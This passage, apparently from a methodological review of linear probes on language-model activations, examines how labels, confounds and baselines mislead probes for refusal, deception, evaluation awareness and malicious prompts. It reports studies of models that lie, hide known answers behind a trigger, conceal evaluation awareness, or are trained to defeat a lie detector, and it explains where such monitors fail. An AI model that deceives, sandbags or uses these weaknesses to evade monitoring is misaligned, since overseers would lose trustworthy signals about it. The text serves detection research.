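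Two of the replies that Kazei quotes suggest how this might happen. When asked for the Treasury Secretary in the second Trump administration in January 2025, the model replied, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury", and graded its reply as a refusal. When asked about Ridley Scott's 2024 sequel to *Gladiator*, it replied that there is no such film, and graded its reply as wrong. Both replies deny that something real exists. The most obvious difference is that the one graded as a refusal opens with "As of".

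The probe detected the same opening. Kazei ran the probe's weights through the model's output step to see which tokens the probe's direction matches most closely. The top ten were all versions of "as", and the next was "there", the second most common opening for a refusal. Kazei concludes that the probe detects the opening the model is about to write rather than general self-knowledge.

The probe might be detecting only the wording of the question, because the model refused only questions about events after its training data ends, and nearly all of those name a year. Kazei therefore trained a *text-only baseline*, a classifier given the question's word counts but not the model's activations.

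| Method | Accuracy, refusals against wrong answers |
|---|---|
| always guess "wrong" | 73.2% |
| text-only baseline | 82.0% |
| probe | 89.4% |

The probe beats guessing by 16.2 percentage points, and a baseline classifier that sees only the words of the question beats guessing by 8.8, so the probe leads the baseline by 7.4 points. On questions about recent events, it leads by 9.6 points. The activations therefore contain information about refusal that the baseline couldn't get from the question. That information could still be the planned opening of the response, so the baseline doesn't remove the circularity.

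Kazei also had Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade all 784 replies with the help of web searches. It agreed with Qwen on 682 of them, or 87.0%. Two graders who assigned labels independently, each with the same overall frequencies as these two, would agree on 40.9%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over that chance level the graders achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.870 - 0.409}{1 - 0.409} = 0.78$$

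This is usually considered substantial agreement. But Gemini graded 38 of Qwen's 147 refusals as wrong answers, about a quarter of the category that the probe was supposed to detect. With Gemini's labels, the probe's accuracy was 87.1%, and its lead over a word-frequency baseline fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. (The 7.7 differs slightly from the 7.4 above because Kazei refitted the baseline.)

About half of the lead therefore depended on which model graded the replies. Gemini may not be right in every case, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with Qwen on all 30 replies in a smaller sample. All three graders applied the same rule to the same text, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms their agreement is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

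A researcher could instead ask the model what state it is in. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tried this in *Don't Ask* with eight models and four states, including interest and wellbeing. After every turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then compared the rating with a probe for the same state. Where the ratings and the probe were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when applied to the response that came before the question, and 13.6% when applied to the first token of the answer.

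Asking the model about its internal state moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the user's ordinary next message. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply moved it by the same median amount. A label obtained by asking may therefore describe the model's state after the question rather than the state before it, which is what the probe's user wants to know.

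### Labels from written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes contains a statement such as "this looks like a test" or "I should hide this from the user". Researchers can have a judge look for such statements and label the responses accordingly. The positive labels are often good, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the negative labels are a problem. If a response counts as deceptive only when the model writes down its intention, then every case of unspoken deception gets the label "honest". Researchers using these labels can't tell whether a classifier detects deception or only writing about deception.

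Suppose the model recognised the attack in 16 of the 24 responses that the team labelled "adversarial" but mentioned it in its reasoning in only 10 of those 16. Labels based on the reasoning would then give 10 positives and 14 negatives.

| What the probe detects | Flagged | Apparent false positives | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a written mention of the attack | 10 | 0 of 14 | 100% |
| recognition of the attack | 16 | 6 of 14 | 75% |

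These numbers would lead the team to discard the recognition probe it wanted and keep the one that detects the written mention.

Evidence about recent models suggests that unspoken cases can be common. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two versions of Claude. Asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share in which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who relied on spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often. (The follow-up question may itself have prompted some of the recognition.)

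Donnelly and colleagues then built a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its final answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, but not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The probes were trained on the original model, most of them using its written reasoning, in which a judge had marked mentions of being tested.

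On the model organism, the best of these probes predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four sets of prompts. On two of the sets it was no better than chance. On the third it reached 0.850, but the prompts in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the fourth, a collection of real conversations called WildChat, it did fairly well (0.794) without this problem.

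These results fit the objection that probes trained on cases the model puts into words may miss cases it doesn't. But the symbol is also an output, and it may be a poor label in some cases. On one of the two sets where the probe failed, the original model remarked in 27% of its reasoning that the user was testing it, while the model organism wrote the symbol in only 4.8% of its answers. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be labeling errors.

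### A test that separates belief from output

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to find out which answer a model believes when it gives a different one. One way to do this is to tell the model to lie, record its activations and train a probe to name the right answer. With only two options, the probe can succeed without detecting what the model believes. If A is right and the model lies by choosing B, a probe that detects only the choice of B can name A by elimination. Training would produce this rule because in every example the right answer is the one the model doesn't give.

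A two-option probe of this kind scored 0.985. Dingeto then applied a *belief-versus-output test*, which makes two changes.

1. The questions have more than two options, and the right answer appears equally often in each position. If the model lies by choosing B, then A, C and D all remain possible, and a guess among them is right a third of the time.
2. The researcher trains the probe on questions that the model answers honestly and tests it on questions where the model hides the answer. On honest answers, the output and the belief coincide. A probe that learned to copy the output will then choose the lie.

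Under this test, the two-option probe fell to chance. A probe that strictly copied the output would have scored below chance, so the result doesn't show exactly what the probe had learned. But its score of 0.985 was not evidence that it had found the belief.

Dingeto's own method survived. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The researcher first collects questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to hide the answer. The activation at the last token of each answer option gives one list of numbers per option. For each question, the researcher subtracts the average list for the wrong options from the list for the right one, and then averages these differences over all the questions:

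$$w = \text{average of } \left( x_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}} \right)$$

For a new question, each option's score is $x \cdot w$, and the highest score marks the option that the model recognises. If options A to D score 0.2, 1.4, 0.5 and −0.1, the method picks B, even if the model answers D. The options are part of the prompt, so their tokens all come before the model's answer.

Dingeto told eight models from five developers to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The method identified the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy (the share correct for each option, averaged over the options) between 0.70 and 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer correctly, it scored between 0.28 and 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

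Several other results make it unlikely that the method reads the output in disguise or picks the most plausible-sounding option:

- In Gemma-2-9b, a model from Google, the signal was strongest at layer 24 of 43 and faded towards the output. Kazei's probe for refusal openings was best at the very last layer.
- On a version of that model that Dingeto trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, the method scored 0.82. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.30.
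- After training that removed hazardous knowledge from the model, the score on questions about that knowledge dropped from 0.85 to 0.39. On questions that the model had never known, it was 0.35.
- When Dingeto added $w$ to the activations of a wrong option, the model chose that option more often.

The method still takes its labels from outputs, because it uses the model's honest answers to identify which questions the model knows. It compensates by testing the probe where the model's output and belief should differ. This assumes that the belief stays the same when the model is told to lie, which is also the assumption behind neutral elicitation in the previous section. The method also needs a list of candidate answers, and a model can be trained to defeat it. When Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition, the score fell to 0.34, about the level for unknown questions, although the model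 could still answer 71% of the questions correctly when given its trigger.

### When the output is the right label

If a developer only wants to know what the model will do, the output is the right label. Suppose a company wants to pass a customer to a human whenever its chatbot is about to decline a request. "Refusal" here means a reply that declines the request, which anyone can check by reading it. The labels may contain mistakes, but they record the behavior the company wants to predict rather than standing in for a hidden state.

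The team could make a claim of this kind about its 36 refusals if it recorded the activations before the reply began. It would have to claim only that the probe predicts whether the model will decline, not why. It should also compare the probe with simpler methods, such as a text-only baseline, the probability of a refusal opening, or the first few words of the model's reply. If the team recorded the activations after the reply, the probe might detect nothing that a reader of the reply couldn't see.

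A probe that predicts refusals is a poor safeguard against a model that fails to refuse. As Mishra and colleagues point out, disguising a request so that the model is less likely to refuse it also lowers the score of a probe that tracks what the model is going to do. The probe may still catch requests the model nearly refused, but it will miss harmful requests that the model readily answers.

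## Confounds: other properties that vary with the label

Even with perfect labels, the team's probe could be untrustworthy, because it might detect another property that varies with the label. Suppose all 24 prompts in the "adversarial" category contained a pasted web page, because that is where the attackers hid their instructions, and none of the other 576 prompts did. A probe that detects attacks and a probe that detects web pages would both match the "adversarial" label on every response, but the second would later flag harmless prompts that contain a web page, such as a pasted recipe.

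A property that varies with the label in this way is a *confound*. Cross-validation doesn't expose it, because the held-out responses have the same confound as the training responses. (The dataset a prompt came from can be a confound too, and so can the model that wrote the response.)

### Two labels that never disagree

When two candidate labels agree on every training example, one cannot tell from the data which label a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite.

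| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a "truth probe" only on ally trials, because the model should be honest on those trials. A researcher who wanted a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels, and would get the same probe. Neither collecting more ally trials nor testing on held-out ones would show which of the two properties the probe detects.

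The two interpretations make opposite predictions on rival trials. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 0. Ignoring ties, the probe's AUROC for the truth is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0)$$

On rival trials the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the positive and negative examples swap places:

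$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

The two AUROCs therefore always sum to one. Ties don't change this, because each tie counts as half a pair in both AUROCs. For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

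Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, over three training runs. Because the prescribed answer on rival trials is the opposite of the truth, the probe's average AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994, which is what an ordinary prescribed-answer probe would score. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

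Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, and it scored 1.000 on the same held-out rival trials, so the activations still contained the true bit. The probe couldn't have succeeded by detecting which letter the model was about to write, because the letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed from trial to trial.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained probe about 350. Extra examples alone seem unlikely to raise the score from 0.006 to 1.000, but Jayabahu did not run the comparison with equal training set sizes. The mixed probe also needed rival trials with correct labels, and a developer who has never caught a model lying won't have any.

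The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the mixed probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On one model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although no model lied reliably in this version.

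A probe can learn the right label despite perfect aliasing. In two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. A researcher can't determine from the ally trials which label a probe has learned.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or versions of a model often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals, keeping the model's weights the same.

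Jayabahu *refitted* a probe to the ally trials of each wording. On rival trials, the AUROCs of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some wordings made the model conceal the truth. Jayabahu also applied a probe trained on one reference wording to the other 14 without refitting it. This *frozen* probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

On the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both used the same activations, so the difference came from the probes. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the low score either, because the model lied to rivals equally often (about 80% of the time) under two of the wordings, yet the refitted probe scored 0.998 on one and 0.080 on the other.

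Frozen probes can mislead too. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to the version with the queues, where they scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because the model represents the bit differently in the new condition, but a refitted one can also fail if it learned a different rule in training. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results.

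### Instructions to lie

Most candidate labels only sometimes match the property the researcher wants to detect. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a common method of training a deception probe, which contrasts an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive. The label records which instruction the model received, but the researcher wants to know whether the model lied.

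Those two labels agree when the model is told to be honest and doesn't lie, or is told to deceive and does. If it lies at a rate of $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and each instruction covers half the trials, the rate of agreement is

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

On rival trials, Jayabahu found that Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ was 0.785. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so $\gamma$ was 1 (perfect aliasing), and a model that follows instructions this reliably is a poor one to train a classifier on.

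To find out which label the probe learned, a researcher needs trials where the two labels disagree. If the labels agree on a fraction $\gamma$ of trials, getting at least 25 disagreements on average takes $25/(1-\gamma)$ trials, which is 500 when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99. When $\gamma$ is 1, the labels never disagree, so collecting more trials doesn't help.

Jayabahu also inserted replies that didn't state any value for the bit, so none of them was a lie. Probes trained on the instruction label still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials with new wordings.

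### Comparing each lie with its own truthful answer

A probe that detects instructions to deceive should do badly on lies told without such an instruction. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) could check this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* because their test data included both *prompted* deceptive responses, where the researchers had added an instruction to deceive, and *spontaneous* ones, where they had not. Their scenarios give a model embarrassing information and a user who asks about it. Spontaneous responses made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 122 of the 2,928 from Llama-3.3-70B.

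The scenarios in which a model lies spontaneously are not a random sample, so the scenario is a confound. Suppose a model lies only about security breaches, and any mention of security raises the probe's score. One lie scores 0.80, the truthful answer about the same breach scores 0.85, and nine truthful answers about other subjects score around 0.1. The lie outscores nine of the ten truthful answers, so the AUROC is 0.9, even though the probe scores the lie below the truthful answer about the same breach.

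Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore calculated a *paired AUROC*, the share of scenarios in which the deceptive response scores higher than the truthful one. In the example, it would be zero.

With all the lies pooled, the ordinary AUROC was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. On prompted lies, the paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. On spontaneous lies, it was 0.61 and 0.72 for detectors trained on each model's own responses, and 0.54 and 0.53 for detectors trained on ready-made responses. At the threshold the researchers used, the detectors flagged only 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's. The pooled figures were still high because spontaneous lies were fewer than a tenth of the total.

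Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system about the safety of donated goods. The "deceptive" response admits that explosives got through the checkpoint, in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector's scores for the two differ by less than 0.01. A person might hesitate to call that response deceptive. The paired AUROC controlled for the scenario but not for how blatant the lies were, so the result is consistent with either a detector of instructions to lie or a detector of blatant lies.

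*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous lies did almost perfectly on instructed lies, while probes trained on instructed lies did less well on spontaneous ones. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of deception, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, compared with about 0.011 by chance. The two kinds of lie seem to have something in common, but a probe trained on one won't necessarily detect the other.

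### Prompts that look like tests

Format, length and wording have been a particular problem in research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four options marked A to D, that user requests seldom have.

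Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format (benchmark or casual) from context (evaluation or deployment) with a *crossed design*, which includes every combination of the two. The deployment prompts were user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite these requests as benchmark questions to get deployment prompts in benchmark format. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual dataset.

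Length was another possible confound, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests only 113. Devbunova selected 1,076 user requests that matched the benchmark questions in length, then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Standard training used only benchmark questions and casual user requests, while crossed training used all four groups. The last two columns show the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation".

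| Prompts | Format | Intended label | Standard training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benchmark questions | benchmark | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual dialogue lines | casual | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| user requests | casual | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rewritten user requests | benchmark | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was nearly perfect on the two groups it was trained on and almost entirely wrong on the other two, because it had learned the format. Writing style doesn't seem to have mattered. When Devbunova had the user requests rewritten in a formal academic tone without changing their layout, the probe still classified almost none of them as evaluation.

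Crossed training still leaves the new probe other shortcuts. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote every one that was in benchmark format. The first line of a MuTual dialogue also has little to suggest a test, and Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. A probe that labels 100% of such lines "evaluation" may have learned to recognize MuTual dialogue.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of presenting a prompt as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. All the pairs used the same task text, so only the presentation around it varied. For each pair, the difference between the average activations under the two presentations gives a direction that can serve as a probe.

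Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.3749. If the probe measured only evaluation awareness, the wording should have made little difference.

The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion about how evaluation awareness changes with a model's size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that it rises with size, while Manek (2026) reported the opposite. Noël measured the correlation between probe score and size in four Qwen2.5 models. With one evaluation wording and three different deployment wordings, the correlation was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Of the 36 pairs of wordings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël also found both signs in two other model families.

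Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Most of the unwanted variation came from how each model responded to each wording, so testing each probe on more prompts would hardly help. Averaging over wordings helps, and Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine of them, even on the generous assumption that models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

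### Matched pairs and crossed designs

The usual defence against these confounds is to build *matched pairs*, examples that differ in the label and as little else as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style, length and topic, and differ only in the words that suggest evaluation or deployment. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features.

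Noël's results give reason to doubt this. Matching removes whatever the two prompts share but leaves every difference between them, including the specific words that indicate a test. Sixteen pairs written by one person may all use similar wording to indicate it.

Matching works better against a confound like topic, which a researcher can hold fixed while changing the label. *CG-Probes* (2026) describes probes that grade patients' questions. Questions about liver metastases are easy to tell from questions about parking, so a probe could guess the grade from the topic. The researchers paired each question with a higher-graded one on the same topic. They also kept each group of related questions together in the training, validation or test data, so that the probe couldn't score well by remembering topics.

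The team in the running example needs a crossed design. Its data fill only two of the four combinations:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 24 | 0 |
| No web page | 0 | 576 |

Statistical adjustment cannot fill in combinations of label and property that are missing from the data. The team has to collect examples of them, here web pages without attacks and attacks that arrive some other way, such as in an email. This takes more work as confounds accumulate, because each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations. Five such properties and a yes-or-no label give 64.

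A property with no natural connection to the state can also become a confound if it varies with the label in the training data. Klein trained probes to detect negative opinions in Amazon reviews, and selected the training reviews so that one of two properties, the use of negations like "not" or the use of the first person, matched the opinion 90% of the time. In ordinary reviews, negation goes with negative opinions and the first person doesn't, but the probes came to rely on the first person at least as much as on negation.

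A few examples where the label and the confound disagree can also help choose between probes. Klein trained probes on biographies to tell surgeons from nurses, with gender as the confound. On Qwen2.5-7B, when Klein changed only the person's gender, the output of the probe with the best ordinary AUROC shifted by 22% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Choosing the probe that did best on female surgeons and male nurses reduced the shift to 13% and lowered ordinary AUROC by only 0.001.

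Both methods have the same blind spot. A researcher can match or cross only the properties he has thought of.

### Text-only baselines

Researchers can use a text-only baseline, like the word-count classifier Kazei used for refusals, without identifying the confound first. If the baseline does as well as the probe, something in the text is enough to predict the label.

Besides word counts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries pairs of words, short sequences of characters, and the prompt's length alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, and a probe on the input embeddings.

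These simple classifiers often do very well. On the 400 prompts that Noël used to score evaluation-awareness probes, a classifier using word counts separated tests from real requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone reached 0.595. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies models that tell users what they want to hear, a text classifier had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. Probes improved on this by only 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama.

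Length could also be a confound in the running example. Suppose that 30 of the 36 refusals are under 50 words long, but only 54 of the 540 reasoning responses are. A classifier based only on whether a response is under 50 words would catch 83% of refusals with a false positive rate of 10%. Its AUROC would be 0.87, counting ties as half. If the team's probe reached 0.90, it would be only slightly better than this length classifier.

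Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting how much of the available room above the baseline the probe uses. If a perfect score is 1, this is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Kazei's refusal probe beat the text-only baseline by 7.4 percentage points out of a possible 18.0, so $U$ is 0.41.

Garg used this measure to re-examine published probes, including Marks and Tegmark's probes for whether a statement is true. On two datasets of statements comparing numbers, a text classifier reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe scores on those datasets are weak evidence that a probe detects truth. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49. The probes, trained and tested in the same way, reached 0.97, which gives a $U$ of 0.94 and can't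 easily be explained by word patterns.

Probes also did well in *Structured but Silent* (2026), where they predicted which capabilities a prompt calls for. On 220 prompts written with misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79% of the time, while three kinds of text classifier were right about 62% of the time.

A probe that outperforms a word-count classifier may still be detecting the meaning of the text, which a person could get by reading it, rather than a state of the model. A stronger text classifier would come closer to the probe's performance. In principle, it could match a probe on the prompt, because the model computes its activations from the prompt and a powerful enough classifier could recompute them.

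The result is also hard to interpret when a baseline scores as well as the probe. Garg compared a text classifier with probes by Chen and colleagues for a user's age, gender, education and social status. The classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98 and the probes 0.94 to 0.98. But the conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so any reader could infer them from the text, and a model that represented them would produce the same scores as one that didn't. Garg concludes that the results can't show whether the model represents the attributes.

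Researchers have to change the text to find out whether a probe uses a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that word-count classifiers could identify malicious prompts with 84% to 100% accuracy, close to the probes' 98% or more. They had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of one dataset. After GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions, the probe correctly classified 96% of them as harmless. The probe had apparently learned how malicious prompts are usually phrased, although the paraphrasing may have changed more than the phrasing.

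### Subtracting a confound

If the team can't collect new data, it can try to remove the effect of length by regression. It fits a line that predicts the probe's score $s$ from the confound $n$, then keeps only what the line fails to predict:

$$r = s - (a + bn)$$

The remainder $r$ is the *residual*. If the probe's score were a linear function of length alone, the residuals would all be zero. If the residuals still separate refusals from reasoning, a linear dependence on length doesn't fully explain the probe's scores.

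A probe for whether an answer is correct could instead be detecting the probability the model assigned to its own wording, or the length of the answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) therefore subtracts the effect of both from the probe's scores. Researchers can also subtract a confound's effect from the activations before training the probe. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) does this for prompt length, a set of six simple text features, and a compressed summary of the characters in the prompt.

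That paper also warns that linearly subtracting a limited number of features does not remove all information about the wording. For instance, a linear correction for length would miss an effect that appears only below ten words. Klein found the same kind of leftover effect after removing gender from the activations of biographies. Changing the person's gender still moved the surgeon-or-nurse score by 7% of the gap between the professions, down from 22% before the removal.

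### When the control removes the state

Controls can also remove what the probe should detect. Refusals are short because declining a request takes few words, so subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some of the effect of refusing.

Suppose the team in the running example had a perfect probe, which gives every refusal a score of 1 and every reasoning response a score of 0. Of the 84 short responses, 30 are refusals, so the average score among short responses is 0.36. Of the 492 long responses, 6 are refusals, so the average is 0.01. After the team subtracts each group's average from the scores in that group, a short refusal scores 0.64 and a long reasoning response scores −0.01. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.65, and these make up three-quarters of all pairs of a refusal and a reasoning response. A perfect probe would still rank every pair correctly, but a noisy one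 would make more mistakes than before. If every refusal were short and every reasoning response long, the subtraction would remove the difference in scores entirely.

Removing a confound's direction from the activations also removes part of the state's direction when the two directions are similar. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83. If two directions have cosine $c$, removing one leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the other's length, so removing the food direction would leave 56% to 76% of the service direction's length.

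A prompt's format may also cause evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a test by its four lettered options. Devbunova labelled the rewritten requests "deployment" because real users had sent the originals, but the model has no access to that information. When the standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, it may have correctly detected that the model represented them as tests. Devbunova claims only that the standard way of training probes fails to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

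Whether to remove a property depends on why it varies with the label. In the team's data, web pages vary with the label only because of where the team found its attacks, so the team loses nothing by breaking that connection. But brevity results from refusing, and benchmark format is a clue that a model could reasonably use. Removing either one automatically risks removing information about the state itself.

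In these cases it is better to look for naturally occurring examples where the label and the confound don't match. For example, a teacher might paste in a multiple-choice question and ask for help with its wording, which is an ordinary request in the format of a test. A model that represents the situation correctly wouldn't represent it as a test, so a good probe shouldn't classify it as one.

The team already has 6 long refusals and 54 short reasoning responses, which are exceptions to the length pattern. A probe that detected only brevity would misrank all 324 pairs of one such refusal and one such reasoning response. If the team's probe ranks most of these pairs correctly, brevity can't be the whole explanation, and the team has shown this without subtracting anything. But every pair includes one of the same six refusals, so a single unusual refusal could change the result considerably.

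## Testing on unseen datasets and unseen models

The team shuffled its 600 responses before cross-validation, so each probe trained on about 80 of every model's 100 responses and was scored on the other 20 or so. The resulting 93% is a reasonable forecast for more responses from the same six models to the same kinds of prompts. It doesn't show how well a probe would work on a model it hadn't trained on, because the test included no such model.

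A held-out test supports generalisation only over the unit that the researchers held out.

| Unit held out | What training and test data still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| response | prompts, topics, datasets, models | the probe works on more responses like those it trained on |
| topic | datasets, models | it works on new topics from the same sources |
| dataset | models | it works on prompts from a new source |
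| model | datasets, often the prompts too | it works on a new model given familiar prompts |

### Keeping related examples together

*Grouped cross-validation* keeps each group of related examples within one part of the data, or *fold*, as Bogdan and colleagues did with the sentences of a response. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses it for probes that predict whether a document is relevant to a search query. All documents for one query go into the same fold, so each test covers 10 or 11 queries that the probe was not trained on.

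Keeping each group of related examples on one side of the train-test split matters most when the groups are large. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, built a detector for *hallucinations*, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported, and collected ten responses to every question. If they had put a random 75% of responses in the training data, a test response would have had only about a one in 260,000 chance of having no other response to its question there. A detector could then do well by remembering which questions the model gets wrong. Sharma and colleagues split the data by question instead, and they note that the released code for an earlier detector, HARP, splits it by response.

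Even after splitting by question, a detector may raise its score by detecting which unseen questions are hard. Sharma and colleagues therefore also calculated a *within-question AUROC*, which, like the paired AUROC for lies, compares only responses to the same question. On one dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, HARP's AUROC was 0.775 over all pairs and 0.678 within questions. The AUROC of their own detector, LOTUS, fell from 0.878 to 0.821. Each detector's AUROC over all pairs probably came partly from telling hard questions from easy ones.

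*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) trained probes to separate 24 prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, from 24 matched controls. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels still classified all 48 training prompts correctly, but their accuracy was only about 50% under cross-validation. When Frank left out one of the six topics at a time, probes trained on the true labels averaged 94% to 100% accuracy on that topic, depending on the model. The topics are very small, though. Hong Kong has one sensitive prompt and one control, so a single mistake halves its score.

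### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Datasets differ in source, format and style as well as in topic. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, researchers train the classifier on all datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset.

Fomin applied this test to the probe for malicious prompts from the first section, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 under this test. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, but these didn't reveal the drop. The AUROC on them was 0.997, because each test set came from the same source as its training set. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test prompts but 69.1% when the probe was trained without that dataset.

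Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so in these eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. A linear classifier identified the right dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% when Fomin first converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each number is meant to represent one concept.

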